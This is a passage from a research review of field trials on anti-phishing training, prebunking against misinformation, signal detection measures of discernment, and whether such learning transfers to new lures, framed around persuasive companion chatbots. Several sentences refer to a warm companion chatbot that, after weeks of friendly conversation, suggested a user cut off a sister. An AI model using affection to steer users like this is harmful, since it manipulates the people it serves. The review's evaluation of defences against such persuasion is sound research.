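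Other industry figures have very different baselines. The median click rate in email simulations was 1.4% in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, according to the vendor announcement *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Help Net Security). Because baselines vary this much, a company can't learn much by comparing its click rate with an industry average.

A falling click rate can mislead. An older study, *Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024), describes a US healthcare organisation that sent 20 simulated attacks to 5,416 employees and required frequent clickers to take a course. Their click rate fell, but so did everyone else's, and there was no sign that the course sped up the decline. Without the other employees for comparison, the course would have looked successful. Click logs are also hard to interpret because only people who click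 get the lesson. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* addresses this problem with data from 17 campaigns at a university.

### Trials with an untrained group

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, because all groups face the same lures and the same holidays. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, to five groups. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, with ten different lures used across the study. In four groups, employees who clicked the link got a lesson, which was either a page to read or a set of questions to answer, and either generic or about the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group got no training, and employees who clicked saw only an error page.

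Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of failing, and their average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of lure had a much larger effect on the failure rate than training did.

| Subject of the email | Failure rate, untrained group | Failure rates, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
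| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training reduced failures by about two-thirds for one weak phishing lure but had almost no effect for the strongest. Attackers choose the lure, so they can send the kind that training barely affects. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked a phishing link, and by the end of the eighth month, 56% had done so at least once.

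One reason for the small effect is that few people studied the lesson. In a typical simulation about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% saw no training that month. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the cause, because employees were about as likely to finish a repeat session as their first one. The trial is therefore better evidence of what employers can expect from embedded training as they usually run it than of what a person would gain from studying a good lesson carefully.

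Some evidence suggests that interactive training helps, but it is hard to interpret. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because employees who chose to finish a static page showed no such advantage. But finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, while finishing the static page only required reaching a button at the bottom, so the interactive lesson probably selected for more conscientious people.

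The hospital also required an annual security course from KnowBe4. Employees who had taken it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. If the course gave protection that faded over a few months, recent trainees should have failed less often. However, a small but permanent benefit would not show up in this comparison, because every employee had to take the course.

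An earlier trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, but they didn't have to read it. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times, or on roughly 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails. The gap was wider for more serious mistakes, such as entering a password, which the trained half made 2,730 times and the untrained half 2,155 times.

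The training page may have reassured people. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this is weak evidence at best, but it is relevant to the worry that phishing training could make people less wary of a companion app.

Lain and colleagues also tested warning banners above the simulated emails. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for a short warning and 1,289 for a detailed one. Both warnings reduced clicks by about two-thirds, far more than any of these trials found for training. However, the company put banners only on its simulated emails, not on real messages that looked suspicious, so some employees may have worked out that a banner meant a test.

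Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested mandatory training at a US financial technology firm. Before the test, 6,023 employees watched video lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then practised on example emails, and 462 had no training until after the study. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email within three months. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the practice exercises made no reliable difference either.

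The title claims more than these numbers can support. The untrained group had only 462 people because the company needed nearly everyone to complete the annual training for compliance reasons. With a group that small, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 2.8 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with a benefit of 2 points, about what Ho and colleagues found, but also with training that makes people slightly worse at avoiding phishing. It does rule out the dramatic improvements that vendors advertise, at least for these courses.

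Rozema and Davis also tested whether training worked better on some lures than on others. Training appeared to increase clicks on easy lures and reduce them on hard ones. They describe this interaction as not statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the result depends on splitting 462 untrained people into three smaller groups, and there is no obvious reason why a course would make people more likely to fall for an easy lure. The finding would need to be repeated with a larger untrained group before anyone relied on it.

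### What makes a lure work

A click rate means little unless we know how convincing the email was. The NIST Phish Scale rates this by how many cues could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link, and by how well the story fits the recipient's work. Emails with few cues and a plausible story are the hardest to detect. Rozema and Davis had security staff rate 19 emails this way before sending them out. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the emails rated easy to detect, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

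The scale was designed for email, but a warm chatbot would score as very hard, because after six weeks of conversation almost everything the chatbot writes fits the user's life. Rozema and Davis themselves question whether the scale will stay useful now that AI can write phishing emails without the traditional flaws.

Tóth and colleagues studied emotional triggers, which are closer to what a warm chatbot uses. They labelled each of their 31 emails by the feelings it appealed to and checked which labels went with more failures. Appeals to altruism had the strongest correlation (0.070), followed by emails that seemed to come from inside the company (0.060) and those that used personal details (0.046). Curiosity and fear had weaker links, and greed, urgency and authority had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that employees have become used to urgent messages from the boss, and that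 courses should pay more attention to appeals based on trust and helpfulness.

That advice may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. All the correlations were below 0.1. Correlations that small could still be statistically significant because the study had more than 13,000 emails, but those emails came from only 31 templates, and a single strong template can make a whole category look effective. The Jira notice that caught 36% of its recipients was labeled altruism, although it was mostly a routine work notification. An email titled "Can you assist me with this?" was a much plainer appeal for help, and it caught 0.8%. The altruism result may therefore be due more to familiar office routines than to kindness. None of the emails could build a relationship before asking for something, so even a strong result would be little evidence about the effects of affection that grows over weeks.

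### A lesson or a reminder

Where training does reduce failures, people may not be learning anything new. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate what a lesson teaches from its effect as a reminder. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees who entered their password on the fake site saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that they had failed a test and that another failure would mean mandatory training. It didn't explain how to recognise phishing. An untrained group received no follow-up.

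The table covers only employees who fell for at least one of the three emails.

| What happened after a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Deterrent email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and deterrent email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The training page and the deterrent email both worked better than doing nothing, but the training page was no better than the deterrent. The deterrent did better when measured by clicks on the link, whether or not people then entered a password. The numbers are small, since the 7.9% who fell for all three emails were about ten employees. Making the training mandatory for people who failed twice didn't help noticeably, and neither did promising a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email.

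Interviews with 25 of the employees were consistent with this. Almost none had read the training page. Some said they had no time, and others closed it on realising they had failed a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the advice, even though they had fallen for all three emails. Lain and colleagues conclude that employees mostly lack attention rather than knowledge, and that training works mainly by reminding them of the danger of phishing. But they never tested a reminder on its own. The deterrent email also contained a threat and went to the employee's manager, which may have made employees more attentive than a neutral reminder would.

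The trial by Bender and colleagues is the best evidence that feedback works in the short term. One of its authors is George Loewenstein, the critic of i-frame remedies. The trial covered around 11,000 employees of a Florida health company. In the feedback group, employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email immediately saw tips. Those who ignored it got a message a week later congratulating them and asking them to report suspicious emails in future. The company sent a second simulated email two weeks after the first.

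Feedback reduced the failure rate on the second email from 50% to 40% among people who had clicked on the first, and from 22% to 20% among those who had ignored it. The first group was only about 9% of the workforce, so the average gain across all employees was around 2.5 points, close to what Ho and colleagues found at the hospital in San Diego. The experiment tested only one later email, so it can't show how long the benefit lasted.

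The time between emails may explain some of the disagreement among the trials. Bender and colleagues tested people after two weeks, and Lain and colleagues left at least two weeks between emails in their 2024 study. Both teams found improvements. Ho and colleagues sent emails monthly and found a small improvement. In the 2022 experiment, where training seemed to do harm, employees received an email roughly every two months. We would expect this pattern if training were a reminder that wears off, although the studies also differed in their lures, lessons and participants.

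Threats seem to work as reminders too. Bender and colleagues describe an experiment in which a manufacturing company punished employees who fell for a fake email. A member of the security team visited them, they temporarily lost access to the company network, and they had to write a note explaining what they had done. This cut failures on the next email by 25 percentage points. *Phishing your staff*, from the UK research centre CREST, reports that every intervention it tested improved behaviour compared with a control group, but that mandatory training and punishment had negative side effects.

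If the benefit comes mostly from being reminded, anti-phishing training would do little for someone talking to a companion app at home, because a reminder about email probably keeps people alert only to email, and only for a few weeks. The interviews in Switzerland are also discouraging, because the employees knew the rules for the exact situation they were in and still didn't use them.

### What a small reduction is worth

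To illustrate how much protection a 2-point improvement gives, suppose training reduces the chance of clicking on a phishing email from 10% to 8%, and assume each click is independent of the others.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| One person clicks on one email | 10% | 8% |
| One person clicks on at least one of ten emails | 65% | 57% |
| At least one of 100 people clicks on the same email | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

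If training cuts the chance of clicking on a phishing email from 10% to 8%, a person's risk of clicking on at least one of ten emails falls from about 65% to 57%. Even after training, the chance that nobody clicks on an email sent to 100 people is only about 1 in 4,000, so the training does little to stop a thief who needs just one stolen password to get into the network. But if each click does separate damage, it prevents a fifth of the losses, which could easily justify a cheap course.

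Real clicks aren't independent, because some people are more susceptible than others. The average failure rate at the hospital was about 13% per email, so if clicks were independent, roughly two-thirds of employees would have clicked at least once, but only 56% did. Assuming independence therefore somewhat exaggerates an individual's risk, but it barely changes the conclusion about a large organisation.

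The same arithmetic helps the defenders when employees report suspicious emails. If each of 100 recipients has an 8% chance of reporting an email, at least one of them almost certainly will, and the security team can then remove it from everyone else's inbox. In the 2022 experiment, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months they reported 918 real phishing emails, which led the researchers to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 messages. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to check one or two a day by hand.

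Reporting speed matters because someone may click on a phishing email before anyone reports it. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first click and first report for 17 simulated phishing emails that received both. The report came first for about half of them, and in those cases the security team typically had about 30 minutes before anyone clicked.

Training's effect on reporting is less clear. In the trial by Bender and colleagues, the message to people who had ignored the first email raised their reporting rate from 7% to 10%. Rozema and Davis found no significant difference between reporting rates with training (9.7%) and without it (8.9%). Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting. An easy-to-use reporting button and a quick reply may increase reporting more than a course does, since Lain and colleagues found that employees reported more emails after hearing that an earlier report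 had been correct.

Reporting a phishing email protects other people because they have received the same one. Reporting could also work against a romance scammer who sends the same opening message to thousands of strangers, if the messaging service acts on the first reports. It would help much less with a companion app, where each conversation is different.

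## Does prebunking sharpen judgement or only spread suspicion?

Prebunking makes people better at recognising manipulation techniques when researchers ask them to look. It is less clear whether it also helps them tell true claims from false ones, because two large analyses reached opposite conclusions. In the experiments closest to emotional persuasion, a lesson on emotional manipulation only helped people judge what was true when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

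The phishing trials mostly measured how often employees fell for fake emails, and rarely how often they ignored genuine ones. Many prebunking experiments include honest items as well as misleading ones, so researchers can measure judgement and suspicion separately.

### How to measure suspicion

Suppose people catch 80% of manipulative messages after a course, up from 70%. They may have become better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, or they may just call more messages of every kind manipulative. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to Second World War studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static.

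The theory starts from two percentages. The hit rate is the share of manipulative messages that people call manipulative, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that they call manipulative. (Some papers on news define a hit as calling a true story true, which reverses the labels but not the logic.) The measure of discrimination, d', is the distance between the two:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

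Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 70% into 0.52 and 30% into −0.52. Someone who guesses at random has the same hit rate and false alarm rate, so their d' is zero.

Response bias depends on how much evidence a person needs before calling a message manipulative. Researchers call this cut-off the criterion, and they measure it with c:

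c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of zero means that people lean neither way, and a negative c means that they lean towards answering "manipulative". The table compares two courses that both raise the hit rate to 80%.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After a course that spreads suspicion | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
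| After a course that sharpens judgement | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

A test that contained only manipulative messages could give the same score to a course that just makes people more suspicious of every message and a course that teaches them to tell manipulative messages from honest ones.

The difference between sharper judgement and general suspicion matters most when manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative. Before a course, people catch 7 of them and wrongly distrust 297 honest messages. After a course that spreads suspicion, they catch 8 but wrongly distrust 416 honest messages. After a course that sharpens judgement, they also catch 8, without adding false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that severe cases were rarer than 10 in 1,000 in the conversations with Claude they analysed.

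People already doubt news too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People could tell true news from false fairly well, but they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. More suspicion would worsen the more common mistake, rejecting true stories, which can be serious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease. They also cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

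### The dispute over games and videos

The best-known prebunking game is *Bad News*, in which players create and spread misinformation on a simulated social network. In the early experiments, people rated news items before and after playing, and most experiments had a comparison group that played Tetris or did nothing. Based on average ratings, players seemed to become better at spotting misinformation.

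Many of the same researchers then made short videos, which can reach far more people than a game. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five of these videos in six laboratory experiments with nearly 6,500 people. Participants watched either a 90-second lesson on one technique or a neutral video, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral one, and each participant saw one of the two at random.

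The video on emotionally manipulative language improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.49 standard deviations and their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by 0.25. When the researchers repeated the experiment a year later, the gains were 0.67 and 0.44. All five videos improved recognition of the technique more than judgement of trustworthiness, and the video on scapegoating produced no statistically significant gain in judging trustworthiness.

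Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers got a single question asking which manipulation technique, if any, a headline used. They did slightly better than similar users who hadn't seen the ad, by at most about 4.5 percentage points overall and 2.5 points for the video on emotional language. The overall gain fell just short of the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile. All six test headlines used a manipulation technique, so viewers who had started to see the advertised technique everywhere would also have scored better.

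Modirrousta-Galian and Higham challenged the games in 2023 by reanalysing five of the earlier studies. Participants had rated items on a scale, so the researchers could treat each point as a possible cut-off and calculate its hit rate and false alarm rate. Plotted together, these rates form a curve that shows how well participants told true items from false ones at every level of suspicion. Unlike d', the method does not assume that people's impressions of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width.

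When the true and false items were comparable, neither *Bad News* nor a similar game called *Go Viral!* helped players tell them apart. Players called more items false, whether or not they were. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports the same pattern in separate data. It also reports that one of the original studies showed participants three true tweets but left them out of its published results. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included those tweets in their analysis.

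Even a clear shift in ratings is hard to interpret. Players may have found the tweets less believable, or they may only have used the rating scale more strictly. If they only rated more strictly, the game spread less distrust than the scores suggest.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more suspicious overall. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped to develop the games and videos.

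*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reaches the opposite conclusion. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in which people wrote letters to elders all made people more suspicious, but no better at telling true information from false. Reminders to think about accuracy had neither effect. Only paying people improved their ability to tell the difference without making them more suspicious. If money alone is enough to do this, some of the mistakes in these experiments probably come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill.

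### Why the analyses disagree

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because the second contains little evidence on inoculation. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who received media literacy training. An extended analysis with follow-up tests included 2,711 who received inoculation, out of 30,530, plus 1,466 who received it together with feedback. Simchon and colleagues analysed 33 experiments, all on inoculation, so their estimate of its average effect is better informed.

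However, Stafford points out that the 33 experiments all came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't make the conclusion safer. Stafford thinks better of inoculation because of the new analysis but still has doubts, partly because of a 2024 study by Emma Hoes and colleagues in which people became more sceptical without becoming more discerning. That study is weaker evidence against inoculation than Stafford suggests, since a later comparison of defences against misinformation cites it for fact-checks and media literacy tips but not for inoculation.

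The studies may share a flaw in their choice of test items. In the video experiments, each manipulative post used the technique that the lesson had just taught, and its neutral version did not. The manipulative posts also weren't necessarily false. Someone who had learned to treat outrage as a warning sign would do well on this test but worse with real news, because true reports can provoke outrage and false ones can sound calm. This would explain why the games failed to improve people's ability to tell true items from false ones when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked at comparable items. The lesson helps people spot the technique, but that helps them judge truth only if false items use it more often than true ones.

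A companion app is an especially hard case by this reasoning. The chatbot that suggested cutting off a sister had used the same affectionate tone when it gave sensible advice about a job interview. If warmth accompanies good and bad advice equally, people who learn to notice warmth can't use it to tell the two apart, and can only trust all the advice a little less.

Statistical choices may also have contributed. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* sorts scale ratings into two categories, true and false. If a scale has a midpoint, the paper counts midpoint answers as missing, and it drops participants with missing answers. It lost about 28% of participants overall. People who become unsure are likely to choose the midpoint, so this method may have removed some of those whose judgement the lessons affected. It is hard to know whether that made inoculation look better or worse.

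Evidence from outside the main group of inoculation researchers would help most. One example is *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, which includes an inoculation focused on accuracy. People who received it improved by 0.11 standard deviations at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action, while their judgement of true statements stayed about the same. The benefit is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it shows that a lesson can reduce belief in one kind of falsehood without making people doubt everything.

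Prebunking probably helps people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones when the posts resemble the lesson, but the evidence that it helps with realistic material is much weaker. The fear that it mainly creates distrust looks less justified than it did in 2023, at least for news.

### Lessons on emotional manipulation

In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning to recognise emotional manipulation helps people judge truth. They ran five studies with 7,286 online participants, using headlines based on real content, some true and some false. They varied emotional manipulation separately from truth, so both true and false headlines could be manipulative or calm.

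A video about emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it, as in the earlier experiments, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Discernment improved when the researchers combined the video with a prompt that drew attention to accuracy, because people believed more of the true content. Lewandowsky co-wrote both this paper and the more favourable analysis by Simchon and colleagues, so the result is hard to dismiss as an attack by critics.

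In the interview *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook suggests a reason for the prompt's effect. People who share misinformation often care about truth but aren't thinking about it, because they are wondering whether a post is important or whether others will like it. The video alone tells them to look for emotional language, which is different from judging whether a claim is correct. With the prompt, they may have realised that an emotional headline can still be true.

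These experiments told participants to judge each headline, but people scrolling through a feed get no such instructions, and neither do users of a companion app. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied lessons on emotional language and emotional manipulation in this more natural feed setting, to see whether people would notice the technique unprompted and then leave the content alone. As the title indicates, the benefits were limited.

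In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) included the missing reminder in their full lesson, telling people that a persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false. They used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. The lesson explained how common each group was and which ones tended to appear together. People also practised on three claims with feedback.

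Guo and colleagues gave 749 American participants either the full lesson, one of three shorter alternatives, or no lesson. Each person rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones, from 1 to 7. The false claims all came from an AI. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings for true and false claims.

| Full lesson compared with no lesson | Change in the gap |
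|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 (not statistically significant) |
| Claims on unfamiliar topics | +0.42 |
| Claims on familiar topics | +0.04 |

Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09. This is good evidence that the lesson didn't make people cynical. The evidence that it sharpened their judgement is weaker than the title implies, because the main comparison showed no significant gain. But on a secondary measure, people who had the lesson had an 80% chance of rating a true claim above a false one, compared with 76% for people who hadn't, a barely significant difference.

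The gain on unfamiliar topics makes sense, since people who lack facts have to rely more on how a claim sounds. But its margin of error ran from 0.03 to 0.80, and participants reported their familiarity only after the lesson, which could have affected their answers. About 85% of the people who had to learn the strategies finished the study, compared with 92% of the others, so the learners who remained may have been more motivated.

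Few participants showed signs of using what they had learned. When asked to explain their ratings of false claims, people who had finished the full lesson only minutes earlier named one of its strategies in 4.1% of explanations, compared with 1.3% among people with no lesson. People may use a lesson without mentioning it, but such a low figure casts doubt on how often anyone would recall a technique months later.

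The reminder may matter more than the modest results in people suggest. Guo and colleagues gave the same lessons to language models that judged claims while role-playing American adults. When one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned the strategies without the reminder, it believed true claims less and false claims as much as before. With the reminder, it believed true claims more and false claims less. The experiment didn't detect this pattern in people, so the result is only a hint about how a lesson on manipulation could go wrong.

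A lesson based on misinformation also teaches little about warmth. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Liking, or persuading people through their fondness for someone, appeared in only about 5% to 7%. The video on emotional language likewise concentrates on outrage, anger and other strong feelings. Someone could master these lessons and still have almost no practice with affection, the main thing that makes a companion app persuasive.

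The accuracy prompt is hard to adapt as well. Asking "Is this true?" is useful for a headline, but no fact-checker can settle advice about the future, such as "You might be happier without your sister." A better prompt might ask whether the advice would still seem sensible coming from a stranger, but none of these experiments tested anything like that.

### How long the effects last

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed people for about a month after prebunking. Its five experiments tested three formats with 11,759 American participants. The results varied considerably, according to *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates.

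| Format | Effect without a booster |
|---|---|
| Text on the scientific consensus about climate change | Weaker and inconclusive at 30 days |
| *Bad News* game | No longer significant at 9 days |
| Video on emotionally manipulative language | Still present at 30 days |

The three lessons covered different material and used different tests, so these figures don't show that videos are the best format in general. In every format the effect fell fastest in the first few days. Up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one experiment by day 30, which makes the later results less certain.

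People who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better later, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. Maertens and colleagues gave some people a booster after ten days. In the last video experiment, a booster that repeated how to spot manipulation preserved the full original effect at 30 days. Repeating the threat warning alone, or showing the original video again, preserved about 86%. The boosters for the text and the game didn't produce statistically significant improvements.

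These results support short, repeated reminders more than a long annual course. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one nearly two minutes long, so reminders can be brief. But the video's lasting effect was on people's ability to spot manipulative content, and Pennycook and colleagues found that this ability doesn't by itself improve judgements of truth. It is unclear whether an accuracy prompt would still help a month later. The follow-ups also covered less than six weeks, the length of the chatbot friendship described earlier.

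Lessons about particular claims can last at least briefly outside the laboratory. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either read an article or talked to a chatbot. For some, the material rebutted rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and for the rest it covered other election topics. All of them then read two real articles that spread such rumours. The researchers contacted 4,385 of them again one to three weeks later, after the election.

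Prebunking reduced belief in the rumours immediately, and belief was still lower after the election. It also raised trust in the election at first, so here warning people about false information didn't make them distrust the institution involved. The gain in trust later shrank. Linegar and colleagues think the election result may have outweighed the effect of prebunking, since people tend to trust an election more when their side wins.

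The cheaper articles reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbots did, but only a tenth of participants read an article, so the study could have missed a small difference. Both formats relied on knowing the claims in advance, which is rarely possible when a chatbot is doing the persuading.

People seem to learn little from having an AI correct their judgements. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or AI-generated. An AI then discussed each pair with them, presenting evidence and trying to change their minds if they were wrong. Accuracy rose by 21% during these sessions. Over the month, though, people got no better at judging new items before the AI discussed them. On new items they judged alone right after talking to the AI, they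 did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start.

The evidence that people didn't improve is more convincing than the evidence that they got worse. Everyone in the study used the AI, so boredom or harder items could explain why scores fell. Each person also judged only a few items at a time. The drop was greatest for fake items, which could mean that people had become worse at telling real from fake, or that they were readier to call things real after weeks of talking to a confident assistant.

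## Does the learning carry over to new lures and channels?

Practice with one kind of phishing email seems to help people judge emails that impersonate other senders, but there is little evidence that it helps with texts or letters. Lessons on persuasion tactics have carried over to unfamiliar investment pitches, although a single lesson had no detectable effect six months later. These situations are all fairly similar to the training, because people are still trying to spot a fraud even when the sender or channel changes.

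### From Social Security emails to other messages

Robb and Wendel, in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, trained Americans to recognise scammers who pose as the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays US state pensions and disability benefits. They randomly assigned people to four groups. The interactive group practised telling real messages from fake ones, using three fake emails, two genuine emails and a genuine letter. After each guess, the program revealed the answer and pointed out clues such as the sender's address or a link's real destination. This training took a median of 4.6 minutes. A second group read the same tips without practising, a third read the agency's existing warning about scams, and a control group read about internet addiction.

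Days later, everyone judged whether eight emails, two letters and two texts were genuine. Some were real or fake messages from Amazon or the Red Cross, although the training had covered only Social Security. Among the 712 people who completed the first experiment, the control group judged an average of 8.1 of the 12 messages correctly, and the interactive group 8.9. Neither the written tips nor the agency's warning made a detectable difference.

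The practice made people better at telling fake messages from genuine ones, rather than simply making them suspicious. On average, the interactive group mistook 1.8 fake messages for genuine ones, compared with 2.2 in the control group, and 1.3 genuine messages for fakes, compared with 1.7. These averages imply that d', which measures this ability, was about 1.3 in the interactive group and 0.9 in the control group, with response bias close to zero in both.

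Robb and Wendel had planned to test only one outcome, the total score. They describe their other analyses, including those by sender, channel and delay, as exploratory. The table shows the percentage of people who judged each message correctly.

| Message | Status | Control group | Interactive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: Social Security online account | Genuine | 79% | 91% |
| Email: replacement Social Security card | Genuine | 64% | 85% |
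| Email: opting out of Social Security letters | Fake | 43% | 49% |
| Email: Social Security annual reminder | Fake | 68% | 74% |
| Email: applying for disability benefits | Fake | 86% | 85% |
| Email: Amazon delivery update | Genuine | 93% | 94% |
| Email: Amazon declined payment | Fake | 61% | 70% |
| Email: Red Cross appeal | Fake | 42% | 63% |
| Letter: Social Security review | Genuine | 47% | 59% |
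| Letter: threat to seize benefits | Fake | 82% | 81% |
| Text: disability alert | Fake | 94% | 97% |
| Text: Red Cross request for plasma | Genuine | 52% | 46% |

Learning carried over to a new sender most clearly with the fake Red Cross email. The gain on the fake Amazon email fell just short of statistical significance. Robb and Wendel report a significant overall gain on emails from other organisations, but the individual percentages add up to their totals only if these emails include the genuine one about a Social Security online account. Without it, trained people judged about 0.3 more of the remaining four emails correctly on average, and most of that gain came from the Red Cross email. It is plausible that the training generalizes to new senders, but the evidence depends heavily on one message.

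People improved less on the fake Social Security emails, even though they had practised on them. Both scores rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance. On the agency's own emails, people improved mostly by learning to trust the genuine ones.

Trained participants did no better on the two texts. Robb and Wendel find this unsurprising, because the training taught people to hover over links and open email headers, and most texting apps don't allow either. That explanation makes sense, but the test was weak because 94% of the control group spotted the fake text, leaving almost no room for improvement. The gain on letters was small, not statistically significant overall, and came entirely from the genuine letter.

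The learning carried over to a different email program. In a second experiment, 533 people read the test emails about two weeks later in working email software that looked quite different from the training pages. The interactive group judged 5.4 of the eight emails correctly, compared with 4.7 in the control group. They also opened about twice as many email headers, so they were using a habit from the lesson.

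The benefit probably fades, but how quickly is uncertain. In the first experiment, training improved the total score by 1.1 messages among people tested after a median of 3.5 days, but by only 0.6 among those tested after 11.5 days. The difference between these groups wasn't statistically significant, though. In the second experiment, the gain was 0.7 messages after two weeks, slightly more than in the first experiment's later group, and was no longer statistically significant after four weeks.

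### Falling for similar emails again

Unlike experiments in which people know they are judging messages, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* looks at how 19,341 university employees handled 17 simulated phishing campaigns in their own inboxes between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. This gap may exist because clicking and then seeing a lesson changed how people behaved, or because some people click more than others anyway.

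The researchers made two adjustments to separate these explanations. First, they gave more weight to people who acted out of character, such as someone who clicked after ignoring every earlier email, to make the past behaviour of those who clicked and those who didn't more alike. Second, they added information about each person's lasting tendencies, such as whether they clicked on their first email and which department they worked in.

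With both adjustments, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 7.1 percentage points. A more conservative estimate was 1.4 points. The researchers treat these as upper and lower bounds and conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. Neither estimate suggests that clicking and seeing the lesson made people safer. But everyone who clicked got a lesson, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have clicked more without one.

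The researchers also recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or workplace references as cues. They measured the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of cues in both by the number in either. For example, an email that used authority and urgency shared one cue out of three with an email that used urgency and curiosity. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 points when the two had no cues in common and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical.

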